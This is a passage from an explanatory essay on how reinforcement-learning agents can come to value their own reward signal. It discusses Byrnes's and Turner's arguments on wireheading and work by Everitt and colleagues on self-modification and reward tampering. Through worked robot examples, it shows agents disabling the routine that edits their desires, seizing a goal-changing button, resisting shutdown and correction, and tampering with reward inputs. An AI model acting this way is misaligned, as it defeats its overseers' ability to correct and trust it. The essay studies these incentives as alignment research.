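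A faulty checking program has the opposite effect. If the program sometimes fails to detect a loaded dishwasher, the robot sees a full rack and an empty register, and gets zero reward. Each failure lowers the value of loading the dishwasher. When the program works, the concept of a full register is also active and gets part of the credit. If this is the robot's only job, the value of a full register tends to 1 and the value of loading the dishwasher tends to 0. Under finders keepers, an early concept is protected only while it predicts reward accurately.

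The same arithmetic applies to the robot's concept of itself. Like the register, "me" is active in all four jobs, and it could absorb most of the value if the robot didn't also think of itself while standing idle in the hall, where no reward comes. Each of these idle moments reduces the value of "me". If they happen regularly, the value of the general self-concept tends to zero and the jobs recover their full value. A narrower concept, such as "me finishing what I started", is active mostly when things go well and would keep more of its credit, as happens with the prize-winner who credits their own skill.

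### Weak and strong wireheading drives

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* distinguishes two ways of wanting reward. An agent with a *weak wireheading drive* wants a higher reward, other things being equal. An agent with a *strong wireheading drive* cares only about getting a higher reward. Byrnes later described the strong drive slightly differently, as a willingness to do anything for a higher reward signal.

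The learning rule makes a weak drive hard to avoid. If the concept of reward is active during even one positive error, it gains some value, as the register did when it picked up 0.03125. Later experience may remove that value, but isn't guaranteed to. A strong drive requires every other concept to have no value, and even in the four-job example each job keeps 0.2. Byrnes left open in 2021 whether a wireheading drive would appear, but he later reached the same conclusion, writing that a brain-like AGI would have a weak one by default and probably not a strong one. He considers the strong drive trivial to avoid, because it is ruled out if credit assignment has given positive value to anything else at least once.

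That last claim seems too confident, because credit can disappear again. If the checking program were unreliable for every job, all the jobs would lose their value while the register kept its own. The robot would then be moving toward a strong drive, even though it once valued other things. But removing value from everything else in a large world model would take very many errors. *Reward button alignment* suggests how much effort a designer might need to produce such a single-minded agent on purpose. As a precaution, Byrnes would turn off the agent's other sources of reward, such as curiosity, and reset its value function to zero before anyone pressed the button.

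People fit the prediction fairly well if wanting reward is roughly the same as wanting to feel good. Nearly everyone wants to feel good and also cares about other things. Byrnes warns that the comparison is rough, since pleasure has a complicated relationship with the brain's actual reward signal.

The word "weak" can also mislead. If the robot that values the register at 0.8 and each job at 0.2 simply adds these scores, it would give up any three of its four jobs to fill the register, and would be indifferent between filling the register and doing all four jobs with no reward. Its drive is still weak under the 2021 definition, because it cares about other things. The example also treats the register as either full or empty. If the score grew with the number the robot imagined in the register, a large enough number would outweigh all the jobs together.

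Byrnes suggests that designers could look for the concept of reward inside the world model and lock its value at neutral. He says they would "somehow" do this with better tools for reading a network. They would have to find every version of the concept, including "10 points are coming".

### Turner's argument

In 2022 Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. By this test, the robot with values of 0.8 and 0.2 is a reward optimizer, although its wireheading drive is weak in Byrnes's sense. The robot that learned its jobs first and values the register at 0.05 is not a reward optimizer.

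Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as the decisions to enter the restaurant and take out a wallet. If the person never thought about reward before it arrived, there was no reward-directed thought to strengthen. But if they went in thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", their brain strengthens that thought too, and they become a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward.

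Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something pleasant that any agent would want, so he replaces it with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button to deliver reward whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The AI has been thinking about rubbish, so the presses strengthen its habits of spotting and grabbing rubbish. Later it works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its own tendency to press it. Turner asks why it would want that, given that no thought about the button has ever moved it to act.

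The mathematics of a simple *policy-gradient* method, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions, makes his point clearer. After the agent takes action a in situation s and receives a total reward R, the method changes the policy's parameters θ by:

Δθ = αR ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely. Suppose the robot is equally likely to load the dishwasher or sweep the floor, and a separate adjustable score controls each option. It loads the dishwasher and receives R = 1. With α = 0.5, the dishwasher's score rises by 0.25 and the floor's falls by 0.25, which raises the probability of loading the dishwasher from 50% to about 62%. R only sets the size of the change. The policy doesn't receive R as an input, and nothing in the formula requires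 the policy to represent reward.

Some theorems in reinforcement learning seem to contradict Turner. They guarantee that, under certain conditions, a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, one method with such a guarantee, keeps a table of the value of every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. If the greatest reward comes from taking drugs on the other side of the world, the value of that reward eventually reaches the agent's present situation, and the agent sets off to get the drugs. Turner replies that the theorems don't apply to real agents, because a real agent can't try every action at least once without soon destroying itself.

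He has since qualified the argument twice. In November 2022 he withdrew the flat statement that an agent that doesn't think about reward beforehand will not become a reward optimizer. He now allows that credit assignment could connect a mere prediction of reward to an action and so create a new motive, though he thinks the most direct route is for the agent to already be acting for the sake of reward. In September 2023 he limited the post's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

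The first revision matters for the household robot because the robot may predict the number in its register during every job without ever acting for the sake of that number. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, predicting the number is enough for the register to gain value, because the concept only has to be active. Turner's original statement is most likely to hold for an agent that has no concept of reward or rarely uses it while working.

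Turner also asks why anyone would single out reward-directed thinking. An agent could think about a blue wall at the moment of reward too, and nobody worries that it will make blue walls its goal. In the four-job example, the robot sees the kitchen's blue wall whether or not a reward arrives, so the wall predicts reward badly and loses its value, but a full register accompanies every reward, whatever the job. This is a reason to take the register more seriously than the wall, though it doesn't show that the agent will come to value the register most.

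### Whether capable agents will optimize for reward

Some critics of Turner's conclusion argue that training should favour a policy of choosing whatever leads to reward over a policy of completing the task. If the agent understands its situation, the first policy will earn more reward wherever the two differ, and training favours policies that earn more. A defender of Turner's conclusion replied to one critic that the agent may not explore enough to encounter the difference. The critic thought this would help only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition.

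The defender then argued that if the first few rewards all come from completed tasks, the agent might come to want task completion, reward or both, and it is hard to predict which. This seems right, and the early period matters because of blocking. But over a longer period, the example of the faulty checking program supports the critic, because value moves from the task to the register each time the robot has both reward and task in mind and gets one without the other.

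A different reply, from a cognitive neuroscientist who has worked on dopamine, accepts Turner's point for model-free methods but denies that it covers the agents people should worry about. He argues that a capable model-based agent predicts the results of its actions and picks the action with the highest estimated future reward, so the better its estimates, the more closely it will optimize for reward. He thinks people do this too, but badly. Most say they would refuse to enter an "experience machine" that replaced their life with a maximally rewarding simulation. He thinks this is partly because they picture the family they would abandon so vividly that it outweighs everything else in a rough estimate. This explanation is possible, but it makes his claim hard to test on people, because any refusal of reward can count as a poor estimate.

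The reply also depends on what the planner uses to rank plans. A robot could use its world model to predict the number each plan would put in the register, then pick the plan with the highest number. Such a robot would overwrite the register as soon as it understood how. Byrnes's agent instead scores each plan with its current value function, so it may reject a plan that it correctly predicts would bring an enormous reward.

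However, further learning can bring its scores closer to the reward it would receive. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that continued updates make an agent's desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its errors and loopholes. Wireheading is a special case of this. Some updating is necessary because the value function starts out random and useless, but too much brings the agent closer to wanting whatever the reward function rewards. Byrnes thinks stopping all updates after a fixed time would be too crude, and he has no elegant solution. On this point he is closer to Turner's critics than his remarks about finders keepers suggest. A capable model-based agent need not want reward at first, but its early desires become less able to prevent this the longer it learns from a flawed reward function.

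Turner's restriction to model-free methods may not give a clean boundary either. Another critic points out that a model-free method can train a network to plan with its own model, and such a network might optimize for reward. A model-based method can also produce an agent that doesn't optimize for reward. The Sokoban player DRC did learn to plan, but its plans were about where to push boxes, which a network can plan without any concept of reward.

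## Valuing one's own desires, judgement and planning

An agent can come to value parts of its machinery other than reward. The household robot might value its plans, its considered judgement, its desires, or being a certain kind of robot. The concepts of these things gain and lose value by the same credit-assignment rule as the concept of the reward register. They also add a complication, because an agent can like a thing but dislike the thought of itself wanting it.

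### The thing and the thought of oneself with it

The woman who turned down heroin liked the idea of the rush but disliked the thought of herself taking the drug. To express this distinction, Byrnes writes S(X) for the thought of having X on one's mind, where X is any thought. If X is the thought of an apple, S(X) is roughly "there's an apple on my mind". For a child doing homework, X might be "what's the square root of 121?" and S(X) might be "I'm concentrating on my homework". When X is an action the person could take right now, Byrnes treats S(X) as the intention to take it.

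S(apple) is partly endogenous even though an apple is an outside thing, because it also refers to what the agent is thinking.

S(X) gains value from the thoughts that tend to accompany it, including X itself. A tired person likes the thought "I'm going to sleep now" largely because it brings the soft pillow to mind. Thoughts about oneself also bring up other thoughts about oneself, such as how diligent the homework would look to other people or whether it fits a New Year's resolution. A child working out the square root of 121 isn't thinking about any of that, so S(homework) can score well while the homework itself scores badly. Liking S(homework) also makes the homework a little more appealing.

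X and S(X) can each be liked or disliked, which gives four combinations:

| X | S(X) | Example | What the person might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | Liked | Going to sleep when tired | "I want to go to sleep" |
| Liked | Disliked | A cigarette, for someone trying to quit | "I had an urge to smoke" |
| Disliked | Liked | Stepping into an ice-cold shower | "I really meant to, but I couldn't" |
| Disliked | Disliked | Eating mouldy bread | "I don't want to" |

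Psychologists call the tired person's desire ego-syntonic because the person regards it as their own. The smoker's urge is ego-dystonic, meaning that it feels like an intrusion.

### Owned desires and unwanted urges

In *The Active Self*, Byrnes derives the difference between desires and urges from how people plan, not from separate sources. He says that a funder of AI safety work once confidently told him otherwise, that urges come from our animal nature and desires from reason.

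Suppose a woman with a train to catch is lying in bed. She likes the thought of herself getting up, and she also likes the feel of the pillow. A thought with a high score sets off planning to make it come true, so she may plan both to get up and to stay in bed. She promises herself a mocha at the station if she gets up, but she also looks for reasons why five more minutes in bed would be fine.

The two kinds of planning differ when a plan has to influence the planner's own mind. *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* gives the example of a smoker trying to quit. He might plan to drive to a friend's house so that the smell of smoke will overcome his resolve. To make this plan, he has to think about his own resolve, which brings up the thought of himself smoking. He dislikes that thought, so he drops the plan. The woman's promise of a mocha also makes her think about herself, but she likes the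 thought of herself getting up, so she can keep planning.

The smoker can still make a quicker plan. If there is a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag, he might empty the bag, take the cigarette and put everything back. This takes three steps and some foresight, but he can do it without thinking about himself. Afterwards he might say he did it "unthinkingly", which can't be literally true, so Byrnes suggests "unreflectively" instead.

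Long, elaborate planning therefore nearly always aims at things for which the person likes S(X). Most people's self-models explain this pattern with an Active Self that wants those things and does the planning. If someone scratches an itch while trying hard not to, the scratching doesn't fit what the Active Self supposedly wants, so it seems to come from outside. Similarly, "I am beset by anger" suggests that the speaker is trying not to be angry, while "I become angry sometimes" doesn't.

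Byrnes used to think that people disown their urges because doing so is flattering. He now thinks that, in the self-model, planning is evidence of what the Active Self wants. One case that supports the newer view is a tired person who says "screw being my best self" and goes to bed. They regard the decision as their own even though it doesn't flatter them.

People might rarely catch themselves wanting something they dislike wanting, because checking for the desire can make it fade. To check whether he wants a cigarette, the smoker has to think about himself wanting one, and if he dislikes that thought, the wanting fades. Byrnes compares this to the light in a refrigerator, which is on whenever anybody looks. This explanation may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because most of the evidence for the theory comes from introspection.

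Willpower is one more plan in this account. The woman in bed holds the thought of herself getting up so firmly in mind that thoughts of the pillow can't displace it. Byrnes attributes failures of willpower to a penalty the brain puts on deliberate control of attention, because such control shuts out stray thoughts that might be useful. For example, if the thought of getting up scores 5 and the penalty for holding it in mind is 3, the total is 2 and she gets up. If she is mentally tired and the penalty is 6, the total is −1 and her mind drifts back to the pillow. Byrnes doesn't think anyone has yet looked for a brain signal that imposes this penalty.

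None of this requires an actual Active Self. Byrnes points to people who say that, after extensive meditation, they no longer have any sense of making decisions. Many of them were nonetheless energetically writing books or pursuing tenure. The self-model still has some influence on motivation, because it affects which thoughts bring up which others.

### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew a related distinction in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have some other desire. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to move you to act a "second-order volition". His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. A "wanton" has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which desire he acts on.

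The unwilling addict resembles Byrnes's smoker, but disliking S(X) is not quite the same as having a second-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug in order to understand them, but has no wish to take it. The doctor likes the thought "me craving the drug" and dislikes the thought "me taking the drug". S(drug) could mean either thought, so X must be more specific to capture Frankfurt's distinction. Frankfurt also has a different purpose from Byrnes, since he uses second-order volitions to explain what makes someone a person and what free will is. For Byrnes, a liking for S(X) comes from the same value function as a liking for X, and neither belongs to a truer self.

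An agent may come to like its own desires because they help it get what it wants. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes points out that the main effect of wanting something is getting it. A robot that likes clean plates therefore has a reason to like wanting clean plates, and perhaps to protect that desire from change. But people often want candy while wishing they didn't, or dislike homework while wishing they liked it, so this can't be the only source of desires about desires.

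Byrnes explains this with a part of the human reward function that he calls Approval Reward. A person's brain produces reward when a friend they are talking to seems pleased with them, and also when they only imagine the friend's approval. If the friend could read their mind, a liking for homework would impress the friend, so the thought of liking homework is rewarding. Byrnes thinks the desires people endorse are generally the ones that would impress their friends and idols.

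In 2021 Byrnes assumed that a reward function able to grade thoughts would itself have to be an AGI. He now proposes a circuit centred on a few cell groups in the hypothalamus, although their existence is still a hypothesis. If he is right, a belief can directly change a person's reward signal.

Approval can also give value to the concept "the kind of person I am". *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways a girl might come to take pride in her encyclopedic knowledge of Disney princesses. The cool older children at school might be interested in the princesses, or she might love the films so much that the love gradually becomes part of her self-image. In the second case, she likes X first and then comes to like S(X).

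Byrnes thinks Approval Reward also keeps people working on long plans. Someone saving up to buy a car in three months already enjoys saving, because they are proud of the plan and probably tell their friends about it. A commenter, Hu, objected that the good feeling may come from a sense of progress and needn't involve approval from others. Hu's ageing parents had taken up exercise, and Hu's approval was only part of what made it seem worthwhile to them. The objection is fair, since temporal-difference learning can give value to the steps on the way to a reward. That explanation works less well for another of Byrnes's examples, an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in 15 years. She has never been a doctor, so no reward from being one has yet trained her to value the class.

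Reinforcement learning agents wouldn't have Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do this. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes expects the robot would want to be noticed following the rules and would not take pride in following them. He expects an AGI without Approval Reward to mainly want things outside itself, and to like its own desires only because they help it get those things. Thinking about its desires would then do little to change them, whereas a person who reflects may use a desire they endorse to resist an urge, and end up behaving very differently.

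Byrnes has also considered giving an AGI a self-reflective desire directly. While the AGI watched a video of Alice helping Bob, programmers might find the part of its world model that represents "Alice helps Bob". They could then change this to "I help my supervisor" and make the new thought score highly. This would require an AGI with a self-model much like a human's and good tools for reading it, and he says a lot could still go wrong.

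### Trusting one's own judgement

People sometimes act on a conclusion that has little immediate appeal because they reached it carefully. In an exchange with Byrnes, a commenter proposed that this tendency could eventually lead an agent's behaviour to be controlled by the goals it believes it has. A simple value function is bad at judging long, abstract plans, but the world model can predict how well a plan would serve those goals. If the plans that the agent judges to be good keep earning more reward than expected, the concept "I judge this to be a good plan" will gain value, and in time it might outweigh everything else in a plan's score. The value function would then mostly pass on the world model's estimates. The commenter worried that in unfamiliar situations the goals the agent believed it had might differ from anything its rewards had favoured.

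Byrnes agreed that a concept such as "I will have high expected utility" could acquire a high value and affect what someone does. But he did not think this could happen under just any definition of utility. Suppose he declares that "my utility" is the fraction of shirts on Earth with an odd number of buttons. He could understand this definition and work out how to increase his utility, but he would find it pointless to do so. The concept has no connection to anything that has given him reward, so his value function assigns it no value.

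He also thought that a simple value function could handle more than the commenter supposed. Suppose someone considers picking the lock on a cabinet to eat the candy inside. The world model predicts whether the plan will work. If success looks likely and close, the concept "me eating candy" is strongly active; otherwise, it is weakly active. It is enough for the value function to score that concept. Say, for illustration, that the concept adds 10 points when fully active and the effort of picking the lock subtracts 4. If the concept is 90% active, the plan scores 9 − 4 = 5, but if it is 30% active, the plan scores 3 − 4 = −1. The value function thus scores the plan higher when it is likely to work, without representing anything about locks.

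The commenter then imagined someone who had been rewarded during training for thinking productively. They might come to enjoy this kind of thinking so much that they could direct it at almost any goal. Byrnes replied that this treats learning as if it stopped when training ended. In his example, a woman who has always liked jazz but is now clinically depressed puts some on, doesn't enjoy it and turns it off. She also learns that jazz isn't worth putting on when she is in this mood. A habit of thinking would lose its value in the same way if it no longer led to reward. The commenter accepted this.

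How quickly the robot stops valuing its own planning depends on the learning rate. Suppose its concept "a plan I have thought through" has a value of 0.7, and then such plans stop earning any reward. If this is the only active concept and the learning rate is 0.2, each trial removes a fifth of the remaining value, which falls to 0.56, then 0.448, then about 0.36. Three failures remove almost half of the value the robot places on its own planning. If each plan still earned a reward of 0.3, the value would fall towards 0.3 instead of zero.

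This correction comes only after the agent has acted, so it only partly answers the commenter's worry. An agent that wrongly trusts its judgement might carry out a very damaging plan before its first disappointing result. A long plan might also take years to produce a result, and other rewards could maintain the agent's trust in the meantime.

Approval Reward makes it harder to say what counts as a disappointment. Byrnes thinks a student may keep valuing a way of thinking long after the course ends, because the student imagines impressing an admired teacher. The commenter found it odd that imagining approval would be rewarding in itself. If it is, a person's trust in their own judgement could last a long time without any success in the outside world.

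*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents a similar question about pride as a dialogue, and Byrnes says he went back and forth on it for a long time. A pessimist argues that pride in being honest or helpful needs at least occasional support from real approval and a real chance of getting caught, and points out that people do start behaving badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. An optimist answers that people can care how they would appear to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though the cartoon character doesn't exist and will never approve of anyone. The optimist adds that even if people do need occasional real approval, designers might be able to adjust whatever mechanism creates the need, but the pessimist doubts this.

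### When a score depends on its own forecast

An agent that trusts its own judgement might score a plan partly by how highly it expects to score it. This creates a loop, because the forecast affects the score that it is a forecast of. A simple equation, which is an illustration and does not come from the exchange with Byrnes, shows what can happen:

v = a + bv

Here v is the plan's score, a is what the plan would score without a forecast, and b is how much each point of forecast score adds. v appears on both sides of the equation because the forecast is assumed to be correct. Solving for v gives v = a / (1 − b), provided b is not 1.

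Suppose the robot is considering a plan to clear the kitchen table before guests arrive, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.5. It starts with a forecast of 0, so the plan scores 0.4. It then sets the forecast to that score, which raises the score to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Repeating this update gives 0.7, then 0.75, and the scores approach 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The robot's confidence in its own judgement nearly doubles the plan's score, although the robot has learned nothing new about the table.

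Reward can correct this. If the robot carries out the plan and receives only 0.4, the reward prediction error is −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.2, the Rescorla–Wagner rule lowers a by 0.08, to 0.32. The forecast was active at a strength of 0.8, so the rule lowers b by 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.064, to 0.436. The stable score falls from 0.8 to about 0.57 after one trial.

If b is negative, the robot gives a plan a lower score the more it expects to like the plan. With b = −0.5, the score goes from 0.4 to 0.2, then to 0.3 and 0.25, and settles at about 0.27. With b = −1, the score alternates between 0.4 and 0 and never settles, and if b is below −1, the swings get larger.

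With b = 1 and a = 0.4, no score satisfies the equation. Each new forecast raises the score by 0.4 until it reaches the maximum the system allows. If b is greater than 1, the equation has a solution, but the robot will not settle on it. For example, when b = 1.5 the solution is −0.8, but a forecast slightly above −0.8 leads to ever higher scores, and one slightly below it leads to ever lower ones.

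If b = 1 and a = 0, every score satisfies the equation, so the plan is worth whatever the robot thinks it is worth. Byrnes describes a similar loop in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, part of his series on brain-like AGI. He proposes that some brain circuits learn to predict a signal but can also switch to using their own prediction as the correct answer. In his example, an ancient worm-like creature digs in the seabed for many minutes while its surroundings stay the same. As long as its circuit uses its own prediction as the correct answer, there is no error, so the circuit learns nothing. Depression changed the jazz listener's expectations because the music itself failed to please her. If her own forecast had been the only measure of her enjoyment, she would have kept expecting to enjoy jazz.

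## What an agent does once it values its own reward machinery

Once the household robot has concepts of its reward register and of the routine that updates its value function, it can make plans about both. It might fill the register by hand, switch the routine off, or make sure the routine keeps running. Which of these it does depends on its value function, as with its plans about plates.

### Three attitudes to the routine that edits desires

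In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the agent starts with no desires, so everything it wants comes from edits made by this routine, which Byrnes calls the "demon". If the agent later learns that the demon and the reward function exist, it might come to want as much reward as possible, which is wireheading. It might instead want to sabotage the demon to keep its present goals. Or it might want to protect and help the demon, which Byrnes calls one aspect of *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

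All three attitudes can follow from ordinary planning. Suppose the designers are about to install a checking program that rewards folded laundry and ignores the dishwasher. The robot considers the next 100 evenings and has time for one job each evening. If it leaves the updating routine alone, it will gradually lose its liking for loaded racks, so it expects to load 30 racks and then earn reward for laundry on the other 70 evenings. If it disables the routine, it will load 100 racks and earn no reward. It could also build a device that fills the register 1,000 times, but this would take all its evenings and feed the routine false rewards. The table gives each plan's total score for three robots with different values. The numbers are made up.

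| What the robot values | Leave the routine alone | Disable the routine | Build the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loaded rack at 1 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| A loaded rack at 1, a full register at 0.2 | 44 | 100 | 200 |
| A loaded rack at 1, undisturbed updating at 200 | 230 | 100 | 0 |

The robot that values only racks disables the routine because that leads to more racks, not because it disvalues the routine itself. Byrnes expects sabotage like this by default, because an agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps that goal.

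The robot that also values a full register builds the device, even though its drive to wirehead is weak. It may also resist people. Byrnes points out that an agent planning to wirehead would foresee people shutting it down to fix the fault, so it might first try to take control of its surroundings.

The robot that values undisturbed updating likes racks as much as the others do, but lets the routine remove that liking. It does this only if it values undisturbed updating more than the 70 racks it would gain by disabling the routine. If it planned for 1,000 evenings and still expected only 30 racks under the routine, the gain would be 970 racks, and a value of 200 would no longer be enough.

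People have mixed attitudes to such changes in themselves. Byrnes prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that preference reversed, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He is afraid to try nicotine to help him concentrate, in case he becomes addicted, yet he is happy for marriage and parenthood to change him.

In a discussion of these examples, Byrnes said that an agent with desires about the distant future will want to keep those desires, but that other desires, such as a desire to be virtuous, don't necessarily have this effect. Likewise, the robot would gain nothing by disabling the routine if it cared only about tonight's rack and the routine couldn't change its desires before bedtime.

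### A button that changes the agent's goals

Byrnes has suggested a design that would let people change an AGI's goals immediately. It would train perhaps dozens of "assessment functions", each of which predicts one thing about a plan, such as whether it will end in a large meal. A simple formula would then combine these predictions into a score. He thinks the brain does something similar, since hunger adds points to plans that involve food and fullness takes points away. A supervisor could redirect even the agent's long-term plans by changing the formula.

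One of Byrnes's readers argued that the agent would try to stop people from using such a control. The reader first considered the more hopeful possibility that the agent would know only "intellectually" that a change of goals was bad for its present goals, as someone can know about cocaine without craving it. But an agent playing a video game will avoid a powerful enemy it has never met, because it values winning and predicts that the enemy will stop it from winning. Similarly, an agent that predicts that the control will leave its present goals unmet already has a reason to keep people away from it.

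The cocaine comparison fails because the button threatens things the agent already values. The reader allowed one exception: the agent would welcome changes that helped it achieve its existing goals.

Byrnes agreed that an AGI with preferences about consequences would definitely want to take control of the button, other things being equal, and changed his post to mention this.

### How an agent judges a future in which its goals have changed

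The reader's argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goals and foresees what a change of goals would make it do. An agent could be built otherwise. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three possibilities. In their model, an agent has a utility function that scores each step between 0 and 1. At every step it chooses an ordinary action and also chooses which utility function it will have next. The value of a choice has this form:

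Q = E[u + γV]

Here u is the utility of the present step, V is the value of everything that follows, γ is the discount factor and E is the expectation. To use the formula, a designer must decide whose utility function evaluates future steps and whose policy will choose future actions.

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself.
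- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present utility function but predicts what its changed self would do.

Suppose the household robot is about to load the dishwasher, and while doing so it can type a command that makes its utility function return 1 for everything. Under its present utility function, loading the dishwasher is worth 0.6 an evening, so with γ = 0.9, loading it every evening is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose also that the robot would never load the dishwasher again after typing the command.

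| Agent | Value of doing the task and keeping its goals | Value of rewriting its goals | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites them |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps them |

The hedonistic robot counts 1 for each evening after the rewrite, for a total of 10. The ignorant robot wrongly expects to keep loading the dishwasher, so it is indifferent to the rewrite. The realistic robot foresees that only tonight's load will get done.

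Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to set its own utility to 1. For a hedonistic agent, no policy is better than using the bug this way. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep its new score, so it has to stop anyone from restoring the old utility function. Alternatively, it might not care whether people shut it down. The paper leaves open what determines which outcome occurs. An ignorant agent doesn't want to change itself but may do so by accident, just as a Mars rover might damage its computer by running into a rock.

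Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only change itself in ways that are just as good by its original utility function. It can still accept harmless changes, such as faster code. Bill Hibbard proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent also keeps its utility function, but he assumed that it modifies itself only when this strictly increases value, because he saw no other reason for it to make the effort. Everitt and colleagues don't need this assumption, so their result holds even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

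The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the board program to make it report wins.

Byrnes's agent scores plans with its present value function, so it would behave like the hedonistic agent only if it highly valued the thought of its future scores being high. Whether it resembles the ignorant or the realistic agent depends largely on its self-model. If the robot has no concept of its value function, it may expect to go on loading the dishwasher whatever happens to that function. Once it has the concept, it can predict that an edit to the function will make it stop. Forming an endogenous concept can therefore give an agent a reason to resist change even if it assigns that concept no value. But an agent could also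 model the effects of changing itself and still choose as the ignorant agent does.

### Present goals also protect mistakes

Suppose the designers discover that the robot's goal was wrong, perhaps because the owner prefers to wash dishes by hand, and plan to give it a new utility function tomorrow. The realistic robot predicts that if the change goes ahead, it will load the dishwasher tonight and never again. Its current utility function values that outcome at 0.6, compared with 6 if it prevents the change. The robot used the same calculation when it decided not to rewrite its own goals. An agent that judges outcomes by its present goals therefore has an incentive to resist correction, even though it has no incentive to replace its goal with an easier one.

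Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and describe two related problems. If designers intend the agent to learn its goals by updating its utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run, even when it would reveal that the agent's world model is wrong.

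Byrnes gives an informal version of the argument for stable goals in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. Someone who loves the moon would not alter their own mind to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they would judge that plan by their current values, and it does nothing for the moon.

A commenter replied that people fail at this all the time, citing bodybuilders who inject an oil called synthol to make their muscles look bigger. Someone who takes the paper circle for the moon will use that mistaken standard to decide whether to change their mind. Protecting a piece of paper is easier than protecting a distant rock, so the correction looks like a change for the worse. Byrnes thought the commenter was conflating several different failures, such as valuing the wrong concept and being confused about how to get what one wants.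 But the point about correction also applies to the realistic robot, which can't count the error in its goal as a reason to change the goal unless the goal already includes getting the goal right.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study the same trade-off in a small grid. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at time t is:

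R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The reward function has two adjustable parameters, Θ, each of which is either 1 or −1. Each parameter has its own square in the grid, and the agent flips the parameter by stepping on that square. The designers want diamonds, but the parameters at first reward rocks. When the agent passes over another square, where a user stands, the parameters change to the intended values, 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

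With two rocks and one diamond, an agent that maximizes the reward it receives will set both parameters to 1 and push everything into the goal area, for a reward of 3. This is *reward tampering*, in which an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. Designers can't reliably prevent it by adding a penalty for tampering to the reward function, because the penalty no longer applies once the agent has replaced that function.

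The remedy is *current-reward-function optimization*, which the paper traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite their own code. At step k, the agent scores every future state with its current parameters, Θ_k. It maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times t, where S_t is the state at time t, instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). Setting the diamond parameter to 1 no longer helps, because a diamond is still worth −1 under the agent's current parameters.

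The agent's next actions depend on whether it takes into account that its future self will follow different parameters. If it does, it is a realistic agent in the earlier sense, and it avoids the user, leaves the parameter squares alone and gathers the two rocks. If it ignores the coming change, it plans as though its present reward function will control all its later actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so it crosses the user's square, receives the correction, and gathers the diamond as the designers wanted.

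The second agent plans much as the ignorant agent does. In 2016, ignorance looked like a flaw because it can cause accidental damage, but here it makes correction possible. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about letting the user change it.

Indifference to correction also has drawbacks. The agent has no reason to seek correction, so if a route that missed the user were one step shorter, it might take that route and end up gathering rocks. It also doesn't prepare for a change of goals, whereas an agent that knew the user might soon want diamonds could avoid pushing one into a corner.

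These results rest on assumptions that can fail. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the robot's reward function, the robot might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. Another is that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, an agent that takes future changes into account might alter its parameters just to see that reaction.

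An agent that leaves its reward function alone may still tamper with the function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can see only four squares, and it can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then going to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's solution, which is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a diamond to its lens would presumably still know that the diamond is fake.

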